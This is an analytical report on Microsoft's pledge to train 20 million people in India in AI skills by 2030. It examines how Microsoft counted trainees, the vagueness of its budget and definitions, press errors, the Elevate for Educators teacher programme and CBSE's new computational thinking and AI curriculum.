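# Microsoft's pledge to train 20 million people in India in AI skills by 2030

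## What did Microsoft promise, and when?

Microsoft has set a goal of training 20 million people in India in AI skills by 2030. Satya Nadella, its chairman and chief executive, announced the goal on a visit to India in December 2025, along with a $17.5 billion investment in the country. Microsoft repeated the goal at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and added a programme to train two million teachers.

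By its own count, Microsoft already employed more than 22,000 people in India in December 2025, in cities including Bengaluru, Hyderabad, Pune, Gurugram and Noida. It ran three data centre regions there (groups of data centres that each serve one area) and planned to open a fourth, its largest in the country, in mid-2026. Microsoft also owns GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Nadella expects India to have GitHub's largest developer community by 2030, according to PTI's *Microsoft deepening its commitment to India's AI ecosystem says Satya Nadella* (2025), a news agency report of a speech in Bengaluru.

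"Skilling" is the usual Indian business and government word for training people in job-related skills. A "credential" is a certificate or digital badge showing that a learner has completed a course or passed an assessment. Indians count large numbers in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). PTI reported that four IT companies would take more than 2 lakh (200,000) licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Prime Minister Narendra Modi mentioned "140 crore Indians", or 1.4 billion people, when he opened the summit (Prime Minister's Office, *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Microsoft's target of 20 million people is 2 crore, or about one Indian in 70.

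### The December 2025 announcement

Microsoft announced the target over three days. On 9 December, Nadella met Modi in New Delhi and Microsoft announced the $17.5 billion investment, as DW's *India* (2025) reported the same day. The written announcement already included the training target: Entrepreneur India's *Microsoft Invests $17.5 Billion in India* mentioned that the company was doubling its skilling commitment to 20 million. Nadella announced the doubling on stage in New Delhi on 10 December, according to the press material in Microsoft's *Satya Nadella’s India Visit* (2025). The next day, in Bengaluru, he told an audience, "We are now going to skill 20 million people across India in AI skills."

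Microsoft promised in its written announcement to "equip 20 million Indians with essential AI skills by 2030". This is the fullest statement of the target, but it leaves several details unspecified.

Microsoft did not say explicitly when the count towards 20 million begins. It presented the target as double the 10 million goal it had set in January 2025, and said it had trained 5.6 million people since then. This suggests that those 5.6 million count towards the 20 million, and that the company did not plan to train another 20 million people from December 2025 onwards.

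The phrase "essential AI skills" is also vague. The announcement does not set a minimum number of hours or require a test or credential. *Democratizing access, opportunities, and impact for an AI-first India*, a Microsoft web page about its social programmes in the country, describes training at very different levels. The most basic covers digital literacy, the use of productivity tools and the principles of AI. Other courses teach people to use AI in a particular occupation, and the most advanced are for developers who build AI systems. A newcomer to computers who takes a short introduction could therefore count the same towards the total as someone who takes a long technical course.

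The deadline "by 2030" could mean before 2030 starts or before it ends. Panda (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, quoted Amanda Craig of Microsoft as saying "by the end of 2030", which gives the company a year more than the earlier reading would.

Microsoft runs the training through ADVANTA(I)GE India, an initiative it began in February 2024, and said it would work with government, industry and public digital platforms. The December announcement also said Microsoft is adding AI features to two public platforms: e-Shram, the Indian government's register of informal workers, and the National Career Service, a government jobs portal. The features include job matching and automatic drafting of résumés, and Microsoft expects them to benefit more than 310 million informal workers. Using these features does not make a worker one of the 20 million trainees, although Nadella mentioned e-Shram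 immediately after the 20 million figure in Bengaluru.

### The New Delhi summit and the $50 billion pledge

The India AI Impact Summit was held in February 2026 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. It was the fourth in a series of global AI summits, after Bletchley Park in Britain, Seoul and Paris, and the first in the Global South. Reuters defined that term in *Microsoft says it is on pace to invest $50 billion* (2026) as developing, emerging or lower-income countries, mostly in the southern hemisphere. The exhibition alone drew more than 500,000 visitors, according to a government minister cited in News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026).

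At the summit, 88 countries and international organisations adopted a non-binding declaration. Companies also made many pledges that week, and Microsoft's was far from the largest. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) lists $110 billion over seven years from the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm, Jio, and $100 billion by 2035 from the Adani Group, another Indian conglomerate.

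Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, set out that pledge in a blog post. Smith and Crampton, in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, wrote that Microsoft was "on pace" to spend $50 billion on spreading AI in the Global South before the decade is out. They divided the effort into five parts:

- building infrastructure, chiefly data centres and internet connections
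- providing technology and skills through schools and nonprofits
- making AI work better in more languages and cultures
- supporting local uses of AI, such as a food security project that starts in Kenya
- measuring how far AI has spread, as a guide to policy and investment

The Indian training target belongs to the second part. Smith and Crampton said openly that the company had set this goal "last December". The new element for India was Elevate for Educators, the programme for two million teachers, which Smith launched at a New Delhi school on 20 February. Microsoft (2026) described training those teachers as part of the commitment to 20 million people, so they count towards the existing target and make up a tenth of it.

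Smith said at the summit that the $50 billion includes the $17.5 billion for India (Deccan Herald, 2026), so Microsoft had also announced 35% of this sum two months earlier. Nolan described the larger sum as "building on" the Indian investment, which might lead readers to add the two together.

"On pace" implies that Microsoft was extending its existing rate of spending, and the figures in the post are consistent with that. In its last fiscal year, which ended in June 2025, the company put more than $8 billion into data centres serving the Global South and more than $2 billion into programmes for schools, nonprofits and skills. Five years at slightly over $10 billion a year would come to about $50 billion. However, Smith and Crampton did not show how they reached the total or say how much would go to each of the five parts.

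The $2 billion is the closest thing to a skills budget in the pledge, but it covers direct grants, donated technology and discounts on Microsoft products as well as training programmes. Grants cost the company cash, while the value of donated software and discounts depends largely on what Microsoft would otherwise have charged. A school that received a discount still paid Microsoft something. The figure also covers the whole Global South, in a year that ended before the company set its 20 million target for India.

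### No published budget for the Indian training

None of these announcements says how much Microsoft will spend on training people in India. The $17.5 billion covers cloud and AI infrastructure, skilling and "ongoing operations" from 2026 to 2029, but Microsoft did not break down the total. It included its Indian workforce of more than 22,000 under ongoing operations. The release that launched the teacher programme gives no budget. Neither does the company's web page on its Indian social programmes, although Microsoft presents the training there as part of its corporate social responsibility work, the spending on social purposes that Indian law requires of large companies.

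Without a budget, it is hard to tell what kind of training Microsoft has in mind. At $5 a person, training 20 million people would cost $100 million, or about 0.6% of the $17.5 billion investment, which might pay for online material and some promotion. At $100 a person, the total would be $2 billion, more than a tenth of the investment, and could buy a fair amount of time with a teacher. Both would be consistent with everything Microsoft has promised. These amounts are only illustrations, and they ignore whatever governments and other partners contribute.

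The $17.5 billion investment runs to the end of 2029, so if the training continues until the end of 2030, its last year falls outside the investment period.

### Microsoft Elevate and the other 20 million

Microsoft has a second, worldwide target of 20 million people, set in July 2025 when it launched Microsoft Elevate (Microsoft, 2025). Elevate, which now runs ADVANTA(I)GE India, succeeded Microsoft Philanthropies, the company's charitable arm, and Tech for Social Impact, a team that served nonprofits. As well as being responsible for the training, Elevate provides donations and technical support and sells products to schools, community colleges and nonprofits. Microsoft has promised to reinvest a share of the profits in nonprofit programmes.

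At the launch, Microsoft said it would donate more than $4 billion in cash and technology over five years. This figure is also worldwide, with no separate amount for India. Elevate was to have about 300 employees, according to The Spokesman-Review's *A week after layoffs linked to AI cost, Microsoft pledges $4B*, so other organisations would have to do most of the teaching.

The worldwide target is for 20 million people to earn an AI credential, at any level from "foundational fluency" to advanced technical training. In July 2025 Microsoft gave itself two years to reach it, or until mid-2027. By February 2026 Smith and Crampton gave the deadline as 2028 and didn't mention the difference.

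| Goal | Who | What they are to receive | Deadline | First announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 million target | People in India | "Essential AI skills" | 2030 | December 2025 |
| Global credential goal | People in any country | An AI credential | Mid-2027, later 2028 | July 2025 |
| Elevate for Educators | Two million teachers in India, within the 20 million target | AI training | 2030 | February 2026 |

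The global goal has an earlier deadline than the Indian target and counts only people who earn a credential. The Indian target requires less of each person, but all 20 million must be in India. The two groups probably overlap, because Smith and Crampton described the global goal as covering people "in and beyond the Global South". Someone in India who earns a credential in time could therefore count towards both, so it would be a mistake to add the targets together to get 40 million people.

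### Confusion in the press

Some reports confused Microsoft's two goals of 20 million. Digital Watch's *Microsoft pledges $50bn for AI in Global South* listed both the 2028 credential goal and the 2030 skills target among Microsoft's programmes "in India". This implies that Microsoft aims to give credentials to 20 million Indians by 2028, which it has never promised.

*Microsoft to skill 2 million Indians for AI* (Mathur, 2025), a Hindustan Times report on Nadella's New Delhi speech, also got the target wrong, giving it as 2 million people in both the headline and a direct quotation. In Microsoft's own caption for the speech, the goal doubles from 10 million to 20 million, and Nadella used the larger number in Bengaluru the next day. Nadella may have misspoken, or the reporter may have misheard. The mistake is easy to miss because 2 million was Microsoft's first Indian training target, in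 2024, and is now the number of teachers the company wants to train.

Other coverage treated the target as news in February. Panda wrote that Craig had "revealed" the doubling in a panel discussion at the summit, more than two months after Nadella announced it. Craig may have contributed to this by saying that 5.6 million Indians had been trained "this year", when Microsoft had reported that figure for 2025. In a short post about the $50 billion programme, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft to Invest $50 Billion in Global South AI at India Summit*, Smith also mentioned the Indian goal without saying when Microsoft had set it.

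Microsoft's web page about its social programmes in India published progress figures up to 30 June 2026 but still gave the goal as 10 million people by 2030, which the company had replaced in December 2025. Most likely, nobody updated the text. There is no sign that Microsoft has gone back to the smaller goal, and in September 2026 Nadella reaffirmed the company's commitment to AI infrastructure and skills in India at a technology forum in Seattle, according to Open Magazine's *Satya Nadella Backs India’s AI Potential*.

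## How does the target relate to Microsoft's earlier pledges in India?

The 20 million target is the third that Microsoft has set for ADVANTA(I)GE India. In February 2024 the company promised to give 2 million people AI skills by 2025. In January 2025 it promised to train 10 million by 2030, and that December it doubled the number and kept the deadline. The 20 million target most likely replaced the 10 million one, so it would include people trained in 2025 but not those trained in 2024. Microsoft did not state this explicitly in its announcements, and parts of it are inferred from their wording.

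### Training pledges before 2024

Microsoft had set numerical training goals in India before ADVANTA(I)GE India, and its early programmes were small. In 2018 it started CyberShikshaa, a cybersecurity course for women, with the Data Security Council of India, an industry body. According to Microsoft, the course had trained 1,100 women by October 2022, and more than 800 of them had found work. In September 2019 the company began a programme with the Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), a national school board. The board nominated 1,000 teachers of grades 8 to 10 for three days of training, according to Microsoft's *Collaboration to empower educators to impart AI-powered learning in CBSE schools* (2019). The training was to cover Microsoft products such as OneNote, Teams and Minecraft, some basic ideas in AI, and how to build bots.

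The numbers became much larger during the pandemic. In June 2020, Microsoft (2020) set out to help 25 million people worldwide gain digital skills through free courses on its own learning site, GitHub and LinkedIn. Within three months the initiative had reached 774,000 learners in India, the second-highest total of any country, according to Microsoft's *More than 1.5 million people across 21 markets in Asia Pacific reached* (2020). By March 2021 the Indian figure was close to 3 million.

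It is not clear how much those people learned. The worldwide total in Microsoft's *Building a more inclusive skills-based economy* (2021) is the number of people who "took advantage of" the free courses, and they may not have finished one. Six months later, EY (2021), a consulting firm that partnered with Microsoft on a student programme, made the stronger claim that the same initiative had "skilled" over 3 million people in India. Microsoft then used a vaguer word, "engaged". According to its summary for the 2022 fiscal year, it had engaged 5.2 million Indian learners (Ghosh, 2023, *Microsoft Launches FY22 India Impact Summary*). By December 2022 the figure was 7.3 million (Pradhan, 2022, *Microsoft and LinkedIn engage 7.3 million learners in India*).

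Microsoft also made pledges for particular groups in these years:

- 100,000 underserved young women were to gain digital skills, through a 2020 partnership with the National Skill Development Corporation.
- 1 million students were to learn AI by 2021, under a plan that Microsoft (2020) announced with NASSCOM, the Indian technology industry's trade association.
- 150,000 college students were to study AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity in an internship programme launched in September 2021.
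- 100,000 people were to learn cybersecurity by 2022, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft aims to skill 100,000 Indians in cybersecurity by 2022*.
- Nearly 2.5 million central government employees were to improve their computer literacy, under an agreement that Microsoft (2022) signed that August.

Under the NASSCOM plan, Microsoft had a seven-figure target for AI training in India more than three years before ADVANTA(I)GE India. Microsoft's *Close to 3 million people in India acquire digital skills during COVID-19* (2021) still described it as an aim in March 2021.

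The Capacity Building Commission, the government body that plans training for officials, later published some results for the civil service pledge. Microsoft had agreed to develop two 12-hour online courses on programs such as Word and Excel, and a later agreement with the Commission added subjects such as cybersecurity and AI. The Commission reported 310,000 course enrolments and 214,000 completions in the first year of the collaboration. An official who took three courses would be counted three times. Even if every completion belonged to a different person, the total would be less than 9% of the 2.5 million people the original project was meant to serve. That is only one year's result, but it shows that a programme can be open to far more people than complete it.

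### The 2 million pledge of February 2024

Nadella launched ADVANTA(I)GE India in Mumbai on 7 February 2024. Microsoft (2024) said the initiative would focus on rural areas and on Tier 2 and Tier 3 (middle-sized and smaller) cities. The company divided the 2 million people into five groups and explained how it would reach each one.

| Group | Number | What Microsoft promised | How it would reach them |
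|---|---|---|---|
| Students and jobseekers | 500,000 | Basic and advanced AI training | 100 rural vocational institutions and training centres, with the skills ministry and 10 state governments |
| Young women in higher education | 100,000 | In-depth technical training in AI | 5,000 trainers at institutions in Tier 2 and Tier 3 cities |
| Schoolchildren in remote and tribal regions | 400,000 | Awareness of responsible AI use and of careers involving AI | Pilots of three of Microsoft's global school programmes |
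| Government officials | 250,000 | Essential knowledge of generative AI | The national programme for civil service training |
| Learners reached through nonprofits | 750,000 | AI fluency and technical skills | 2,500 nonprofits and other non-government organisations |

The five numbers add up to exactly 2 million, but Microsoft promised the groups very different things. For the 400,000 schoolchildren, a fifth of the total, it promised only to "raise awareness", which a school could arguably do with a single talk. The 100,000 young women, 5% of the total, were the only group promised in-depth technical training.

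Press coverage left out some of these differences. Nagpaul (2024), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says ‘AI is really in the air now’*, wrote that Microsoft had committed to "train" the 400,000 schoolchildren. The headline described all 2 million people as members of Gen Z, although an eighth of them were to be government officials.

The breakdown suggests that each of the 5,000 trainers would have to teach 20 young women and each nonprofit would have to reach 300 learners, which seems manageable. The 100 vocational institutions would have to train an average of 5,000 people each in less than two years, which is a lot for a rural school unless most of the courses are short or online.

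Microsoft described its overall promise inconsistently. In the text of the main announcement, it aimed to "equip 2 million people with AI skills". In the headline, and in a companion release from the same day, Microsoft (2024) promised 2 million people "AI skilling opportunities". The company could keep the second promise by offering courses, whether or not people learned from them.

ADVANTA(I)GE India was part of a global programme called Skills for Jobs, which aimed to train and certify 10 million people by 2025. An Indian learner who earned a certificate could therefore have counted towards both the national and global targets, as can also happen with Microsoft's two current goals of 20 million. According to Nagpaul, Nadella had also pledged earlier to train 100,000 Indian developers to use Azure AI, Microsoft's AI platform. None of the five groups in the 2024 plan was for working developers,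 so this pledge was probably separate.

### The reported result: 2.4 million people

In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it had trained 2.4 million people in under a year. Of these, 65% were women and 74% came from Tier 2 and Tier 3 cities, according to People Matters' *Microsoft to invest $3 billion in India, train 10 million people*. Microsoft later said it had met the earlier target "a full year ahead of schedule", so it must have taken "by 2025" to mean by the end of that year.

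The total is 20% above the target, but little evidence shows how Microsoft arrived at it. People Matters reported the percentages without explaining how the company collected them. Chen (2025), in *From civil servants to college students, Indians are getting trained in AI*, a feature on Microsoft's own website, gave the total and profiled three people but did not explain how the total was calculated.

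The result is also not broken down by the five groups in the original plan, so it is impossible to tell whether 100,000 young women received in-depth technical training, or how many of the 2.4 million were children who only heard about AI. Microsoft could have fallen well short on the most demanding part of the plan and still passed 2 million by reaching more people through the easier parts.

It is also unclear what a person had to do to count as trained. Chen described a course for officials in Uttar Pradesh that covered AI, office software and cybersecurity in one day, while the same initiative included a year-long micro-degree in AI programming.

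The percentages also don't fully describe who was trained. The plan set aside only 100,000 places for women, so most of the 1.6 million women presumably came through the other groups. The 74% figure covers smaller cities but not villages, although rural areas were part of the initiative's stated focus. The other 26% could be mostly from rural areas, mostly from the largest cities, or a mixture.

### From 2 million to 10 million

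Microsoft set its next target when it reported this result. On 7 January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would invest $3 billion in India over two years, in cloud and AI infrastructure and in skills training. It also pledged to train 10 million people over five years through the second edition of ADVANTA(I)GE India.

The new target of training 10 million people in five years was five times the size of the old one, but Microsoft could meet it even if it slowed down slightly. It needed to train an average of 2 million people a year, and it had just reported training 2.4 million in less than a year.

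Microsoft's *Micro-degree, macro impact*, a feature from November 2025, put the number of Indians trained since the 10 million goal was announced in January at more than 5.6 million. Telecom Live's *Microsoft announces major update on India's AI-skilling programme* noted that the company had passed the halfway mark in ten months. A few weeks later, with at least four years left to meet the goal, Nadella doubled it to 20 million.

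### Which trainees count towards which target?

The three announced targets add up to 32 million people, which is almost certainly too many. The true total depends on whether each target includes people Microsoft had already trained.

The evidence is fairly strong that the 10 million target excluded the 2.4 million people trained in 2024. People Matters gave the goal as "10 million more Indians". Puneet Chandok, president of Microsoft India and South Asia, also gave the two figures separately in an interview carried by OrissaPost, saying the company had "already trained 24 lakh" (2.4 million) and would train 1 crore (10 million) over the next five years. When Microsoft reported progress towards the 10 million in November 2025, it counted only from January of that year. Including the earlier trainees would have brought its total to 8 million.

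Microsoft described its December 2025 target as "doubling our commitment of January 2025", so the 5.6 million people trained since that January probably count towards it. HRD's *Microsoft announces $17.5 billion investment in India* gave the target as 20 million, up from 10 million. A caption to *Microsoft steps up India AI game with $17.5 billion* (Das, 2025) referred to "an additional 10 million people", which gives the same total.

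Smith and Crampton were less clear in February 2026. They wrote that Microsoft had set the 20 million goal "after training 5.6 million people across India in 2025", which could mean that the count restarted from zero. But Microsoft would then be promising to train 25.6 million people from January 2025 onwards, more than double its earlier commitment, and it would have had good reason to advertise the larger number.

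The table below shows the most likely reading. "Stated" means Microsoft or one of its executives made the link directly, and "inferred" means the link follows from the wording.

| When people trained | Number Microsoft reported | 2 million target | 10 million target | 20 million target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2024 | 7.3 million "engaged" by December 2022 | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
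| February 2024 to early January 2025 | 2.4 million | Yes (stated) | No (inferred from "10 million more") | No (inferred, because this target doubles the previous one) |
| January to December 2025 | 5.6 million | No (inferred) | Yes (stated) | Yes (inferred from "doubling") |
| After December 2025 | Later counts | No (inferred) | Replaced by the 20 million target (inferred) | Yes (stated) |

On this reading, Microsoft had 14.4 million people left to train when it announced the target in December 2025. If it reaches 20 million, it will have trained 22.4 million since the launch of ADVANTA(I)GE India. On the other readings, the number left to train would be 12 million if the 2024 trainees also counted, or the full 20 million if the count had restarted.

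These sums may count some people more than once. An official who took a one-day course in 2024 and another in 2025 might appear in both the 2.4 million and the 5.6 million. "10 million more Indians" seems to mean new people, but Microsoft did not say in these announcements whether it removes repeat learners from its totals.

It is unclear whether two other groups count toward the 20 million. In January 2025 Microsoft agreed with IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, to train 500,000 people by 2026. Chandok mentioned them straight after the 10 million target and said they would be trained "as part of that", which could refer to the target or to the agreement. They probably count, since the training falls in the right period and serves the same purpose. The second group is the eight million students who are supposed to benefit from Elevate for Educators, the programme for two million teachers.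 Smith and Crampton wrote of "expanding equitable AI opportunities" for these students and did not describe them as trainees. If Microsoft did count them, the students and teachers together would make up half of the 20 million.

### Less detail as the targets grew

The 2024 pledge is the only one of the three in which Microsoft assigned every trainee to a group. In January 2025 it named types of partner (ministries, state governments and nonprofits) but gave no breakdown of the 10 million. The IndiaAI agreement covers at most 5% of the 10 million. It lists the kinds of people to be trained, including students, teachers, developers, officials and women entrepreneurs.

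Microsoft gave even less detail in December 2025, when it did not say how many trainees would be students, jobseekers or officials. It also set no share for women or for people outside the largest cities, although it had published both figures for the previous round. In February 2026 it gave the first number for a specific group, two million teachers, which left 18 million people not assigned to any group.

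There are reasonable explanations for this. The 2 million pledge covered less than two years, and Microsoft could probably name its partners because it had already secured them. A plan that runs to 2030 depends on agreements with state governments that may not have been made yet, and a detailed syllabus written in 2025 would soon be out of date.

The newer target is harder to check. The 2024 plan included a specific goal of teaching 250,000 officials about generative AI, although Microsoft did not publish whether it met that goal. Most of the 20 million are not covered by a comparable goal. If training for jobseekers is slow or expensive, Microsoft can make up the number with short online courses for students and still meet the target. It has also not said whether awareness sessions like those planned for the 400,000 schoolchildren would count as "essential AI skills".

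## How are teachers and students to be trained?

Microsoft plans to train two million teachers by 2030 through Elevate for Educators, which consists mainly of free online courses, digital badges and a membership scheme. Teachers are the largest group within the 20 million target for which it has given a number. Microsoft wrote most of the course material for teachers worldwide and has said little about how the Indian version will differ, so the international courses are the best guide to what Indian teachers will study.

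### The size of the programme

Microsoft launched Elevate for Educators worldwide in January 2026 and brought it to India on 20 February. At the Indian launch, Microsoft said the country has nearly 10 million educators and more than 200 million students. The programme is meant for about one in five of those educators.

Microsoft wants to reach teachers in 200,000 schools and other educational institutions, an average of ten teachers in each. A village primary school may have fewer than ten, so larger schools and colleges would have to supply more. Microsoft also plans to help set up labs and training centres in 25,000 institutions, presumably among the same 200,000.

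It is less clear which eight million students Microsoft means. By its own figures, India has about 20 students for every educator, so two million teachers would normally have about 40 million students. Microsoft therefore cannot be counting every student whose teacher takes a course. It may mean the students at the 25,000 institutions with labs and centres, which would average 320 students each, a believable size for a school. Or it may expect eight million students to take some training themselves.

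The difference matters because it is unclear whether these students count towards the 20 million. They probably do not, but students who took a course of their own could reasonably be included. Counting children who only sat in a trained teacher's class would be much harder to justify.

### Credentials: about 15 hours of courses

Microsoft divides the programme into credentials, community and capacity. It developed the main credential with ISTE+ASCD, an American education nonprofit. ISTE+ASCD's *Learn more about AI literacy and the AILit Framework!* offers teachers three linked courses, which together take about 15 hours and cover both teaching with AI and teaching about it. Teachers apply for a "scholarship" and pay nothing, because of the partnership with Microsoft. These courses probably lead to the main credential, since the partner and subject match, but ISTE+ASCD does not name the credential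 in this offer.

The courses follow the AI Literacy Framework, which sets out what primary and secondary pupils should know about AI and be able to do with it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission developed it with TeachAI, an initiative on AI in schools. Microsoft's *In the Age of AI, Focusing More on the Essence of Education*, which announced the programme's launch in South Korea, lists four learning goals for the training based on the framework: engaging, creating, managing and designing with AI.

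A short module on Microsoft's training site, *Understand the AI Literacy Framework, in partnership with ISTE+ASCD*, for example, trains professional judgement more than software skills. A teacher reads about a school situation that involves AI and decides which area of the framework it belongs to. Before choosing any tool, the teacher picks a question that makes clear who is responsible for the decision. The teacher then writes a short explanation for colleagues and plans one safeguard.

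Microsoft gave inconsistent dates for the credential. In January 2026 it described the programme that includes the credential as "available today", but in a leaflet about the programme it said the credential would start between May and July 2026. If the leaflet is right, teachers could not yet earn the credential when Brad Smith launched the programme in Delhi.

Microsoft promised new credentials for teachers in India's schools, polytechnics, vocational institutions and universities that would also fit "national frameworks". It said it would work with "institutions of national importance", a legal status India gives to leading universities such as the Indian Institutes of Technology, but did not name any. A possible model is South Korea, where Seoul National University adapted the ISTE+ASCD curriculum to local needs and issues the certificate jointly with Microsoft.

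At the Indian launch, Microsoft did not say how long the Indian courses would be, describe the test or list the languages. Worldwide, it announced courses in more than 13 languages but did not name them. The choice of languages could strongly affect how many teachers finish, since many who teach in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali would find a 15-hour course in English hard.

Microsoft also said its credentials for teachers can count towards a pay rise or promotion. In Indian government schools, that would be up to the state governments, which employ most of the teachers.

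### Community: badges and membership levels

The second part of the programme is a membership scheme with three levels, and Microsoft lists what members receive at each. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Offers AI Community for Educators with 'Elevate' Program* (2026), a teacher joins by completing a set of online lessons on Microsoft Learn, the company's training site, and then filling in an application survey.

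| Level | How a teacher gets there | What the teacher receives |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Beginner lessons, then an application survey | A digital badge, a newsletter, webinars, a place on a published list of members and a starter guide |
| Expert | Explorer status, further lessons and an application | The Explorer benefits, plus an online discussion platform, chances to attend events and vouchers for Microsoft certification |
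| Fellow | Expert status and an invitation from Microsoft | The benefits of both lower levels, plus special recognition and exclusive events |

Microsoft said the Indian community would bring together two million educators and enable "peer learning". Under the worldwide rules, however, only members at Expert level can use the discussion platform. Teachers who stop at Explorer level can watch webinars and read a newsletter, but the scheme gives them nowhere to talk to other members. Unless India has different rules, most of the two million would need to reach Expert level before they could learn much from one another.

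A teacher can also become an Explorer without studying AI, because applicants choose between lessons on AI and lessons on general Microsoft tools such as Teams, OneNote and Forms. The two million teachers are supposed to learn AI skills, but Microsoft has not said whether an Indian teacher who chose the general lessons would count as one of them.

The AI lessons for aspiring Experts are more demanding. Microsoft's *Elevate Educator* aims to teach teachers to decide which tasks suit AI, which need human oversight and which should not involve AI. Teachers also learn to check AI output, protect privacy and explain their use of AI to families. Three of the seven modules are about Microsoft products: the company's free AI tools, Copilot Chat, and Teach, a feature of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app that drafts lesson plans, quizzes, marking guides and flashcards. In a companion course, Microsoft's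 *Introduction to AI literacy*, only one module in five is about the company's tools.

The scheme partly renames an older one, in which Microsoft recognised teachers as "MIE Experts" and schools as "Showcase Schools". Microsoft added the entry levels when it changed the names. By mid-2026 the worldwide community had just over 43,000 educators, so two million in India alone would be about 46 times as many. Microsoft's plans elsewhere in Asia are also much smaller. In the Philippines, the company and the education department aim to train and credential 2,000 teachers by May 2027, according to Gadgets Magazine's *2,000 Filipino Teachers Will Earn AI Literacy Credentials from Microsoft and DepEd* (2026).

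### Capacity: labs and centres in 25,000 institutions

The third part is the least clear. Microsoft said it would work with the government to develop "AI Ambassadors" and to set up teacher academies, "AI Productivity Labs" and centres of excellence in 25,000 institutions. It did not define any of these, say how many institutions would get each kind of facility, or say who would pay for equipment and staff. Presumably the ambassadors are teachers who help colleagues and the labs are rooms where teachers practise on computers.

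Microsoft says it wants teachers to have hands-on training, and their institutions to be ready, before AI tools enter the classroom, which is sensible. But the cost depends heavily on what counts as a lab. Microsoft could describe either of two very different efforts as building capacity: naming one enthusiastic teacher as an ambassador, which costs almost nothing, or fitting out a computer room in each of 25,000 institutions, which would be a very large project.

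### What the public partners control

Microsoft cannot require any Indian teacher to take its courses, so it depends on the public bodies it named as partners to do that. It did not explain what each body would do, and the roles in the last column of the table are inferred from the bodies' powers.

| Partner | What it controls | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) | Courses and examinations in the schools that belong to this national board | Access to its schools and a place in its teacher training |
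| National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT) | National curriculum frameworks and textbooks | Course material and national broadcasts for teachers |
| All India Council for Technical Education (AICTE) | Approval and standards of technical colleges | Access to lecturers in engineering and other technical subjects |
| National Council for Vocational Education and Training (NCVET) | Standards for vocational qualifications and the bodies that award them | Official recognition of a credential |
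| Directorate General of Training | The national system of Industrial Training Institutes, which teach trades | Access to vocational instructors |
| State education and skilling departments | Most government schools and their staff | Paid time for training, and courses in local languages |

The state departments probably matter most to the program's reach. Most Indian schools follow state boards rather than CBSE, so Microsoft is unlikely to reach 200,000 institutions without the departments. Yet they are the only partners it did not name individually.

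Microsoft also said the programme would align with two government platforms, DIKSHA, which offers online courses and teaching material for schools, and the Skill India Digital Hub, which serves a similar purpose for vocational training. NCERT had already used DIKSHA to train teachers in AI. In November 2025 its technology institute, CIET, ran five live 45-minute YouTube sessions on AI for teachers, with a speaker from Microsoft Elevate on the fourth day. According to CIET-NCERT's *Empowering Teachers with AI*, teachers who wanted a certificate then had to go through the five videos on DIKSHA and score at least 70% in a test within three attempts.

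That format could reach very large numbers of people cheaply, and it includes a test, but it has less than four hours of video. If the Indian programme uses it, training two million teachers would be much easier than if each had to complete 15 hours of coursework.

The Microsoft session was mostly about the company's products. In *Transforming Learning and Teaching with AI*, Jauhari showed teachers how to use Copilot to write lesson plans, make presentations, summarise documents and translate material into local languages. Other slides covered building "agents" to coach students, tracking students' activity in Teams, and using Reading Coach, which gives children reading practice and supports passages in at least 12 Indian languages. Jauhari also advised teachers to check AI-generated material for accuracy and fairness before giving it to students. In another of the five sessions, a speaker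 from a Delhi college covered Power BI, Microsoft's data analysis software.

### The new curriculum from Class 3

Microsoft presented Elevate for Educators as support for a reform of Indian schools. In the 2026–27 school year, CBSE is introducing computational thinking and AI in Classes 3 to 8, where the youngest children are about eight. Computational thinking here means solving problems by breaking them into parts, spotting patterns, ignoring irrelevant detail and working out step-by-step procedures.

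The name of the curriculum makes it sound more like a course in AI than it is. In CBSE's *Computational Thinking & Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slide presentation for teachers, the board set out two stages:

- In Classes 3 to 5, pupils spend about 50 hours a year on computational thinking and none on AI. Their usual teachers work it into mathematics and a subject called The World Around Us, mainly through puzzles and worksheets.
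- In Classes 6 to 8, pupils spend about 100 hours a year: 40 on computational thinking, 20 on AI and 40 on two projects that combine several subjects. Computer teachers lead the AI lessons and the projects.

A child who goes through all six years would therefore have about 450 hours of lessons, including 60 (13%) on AI itself. The projects can add to the time spent on AI, since pupils apply both kinds of knowledge in them. For example, Class 7 pupils use data on nutrition and daily routines to plan a week of meals.

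The AI lessons explain ideas and do not train children to use chatbots. The Class 6 handbook compares labelled data to a pile of notebooks with pupils' names on them, and unlabelled data to a pile without names, where the teacher has to work out from the handwriting whose notebook is whose. In one exercise, pupils decide whether a spam filter learns from labelled examples, by finding groups, or from rewards. Pupils write no code, and the tests do not require a computer.

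Microsoft's training only partly matches this curriculum. A Class 4 mathematics teacher needs good puzzles and a way to discuss them, and can teach the whole course without using Copilot. Microsoft's lessons on what AI can and can't do, and on privacy and responsibility, would be useful to computer teachers in Classes 6 to 8. Copilot may help any teacher prepare lessons faster, but that is a different aim from training them to teach this curriculum. CBSE calls the curriculum "platform agnostic" and recommends free and open-source tools, so schools don't need to choose Microsoft's.

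### How far the reform has come

Education minister Dharmendra Pradhan launched the curriculum on 1 April 2026 (Ministry of Education, *Union Education Minister launches CBSE’s new curriculum on Computational Thinking*, 2026). By its online briefing on 28 April, CBSE had published the framework and the handbooks for pupils and teachers. It had not yet published the list of projects for Classes 6 to 8 or the guides for marking them, though projects take up 40 of the 100 hours.

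In May the ministry's top school official, Sanjay Kumar, said the curriculum had already been "rolled out", evidently meaning only that the material was available. He added that teachers would train over the summer break and start teaching the subjects when schools reopened, according to News On AIR's *NCERT & CBSE jointly introduced computational thinking and AI curriculum* (2026).

Language is a problem here too. The curriculum came out in English, and Pradhan said at the launch that it must eventually appear in Indian languages, according to News On AIR's *Union Education Minister Dharmendra Pradhan calls for introducing CT & AI* (2026).

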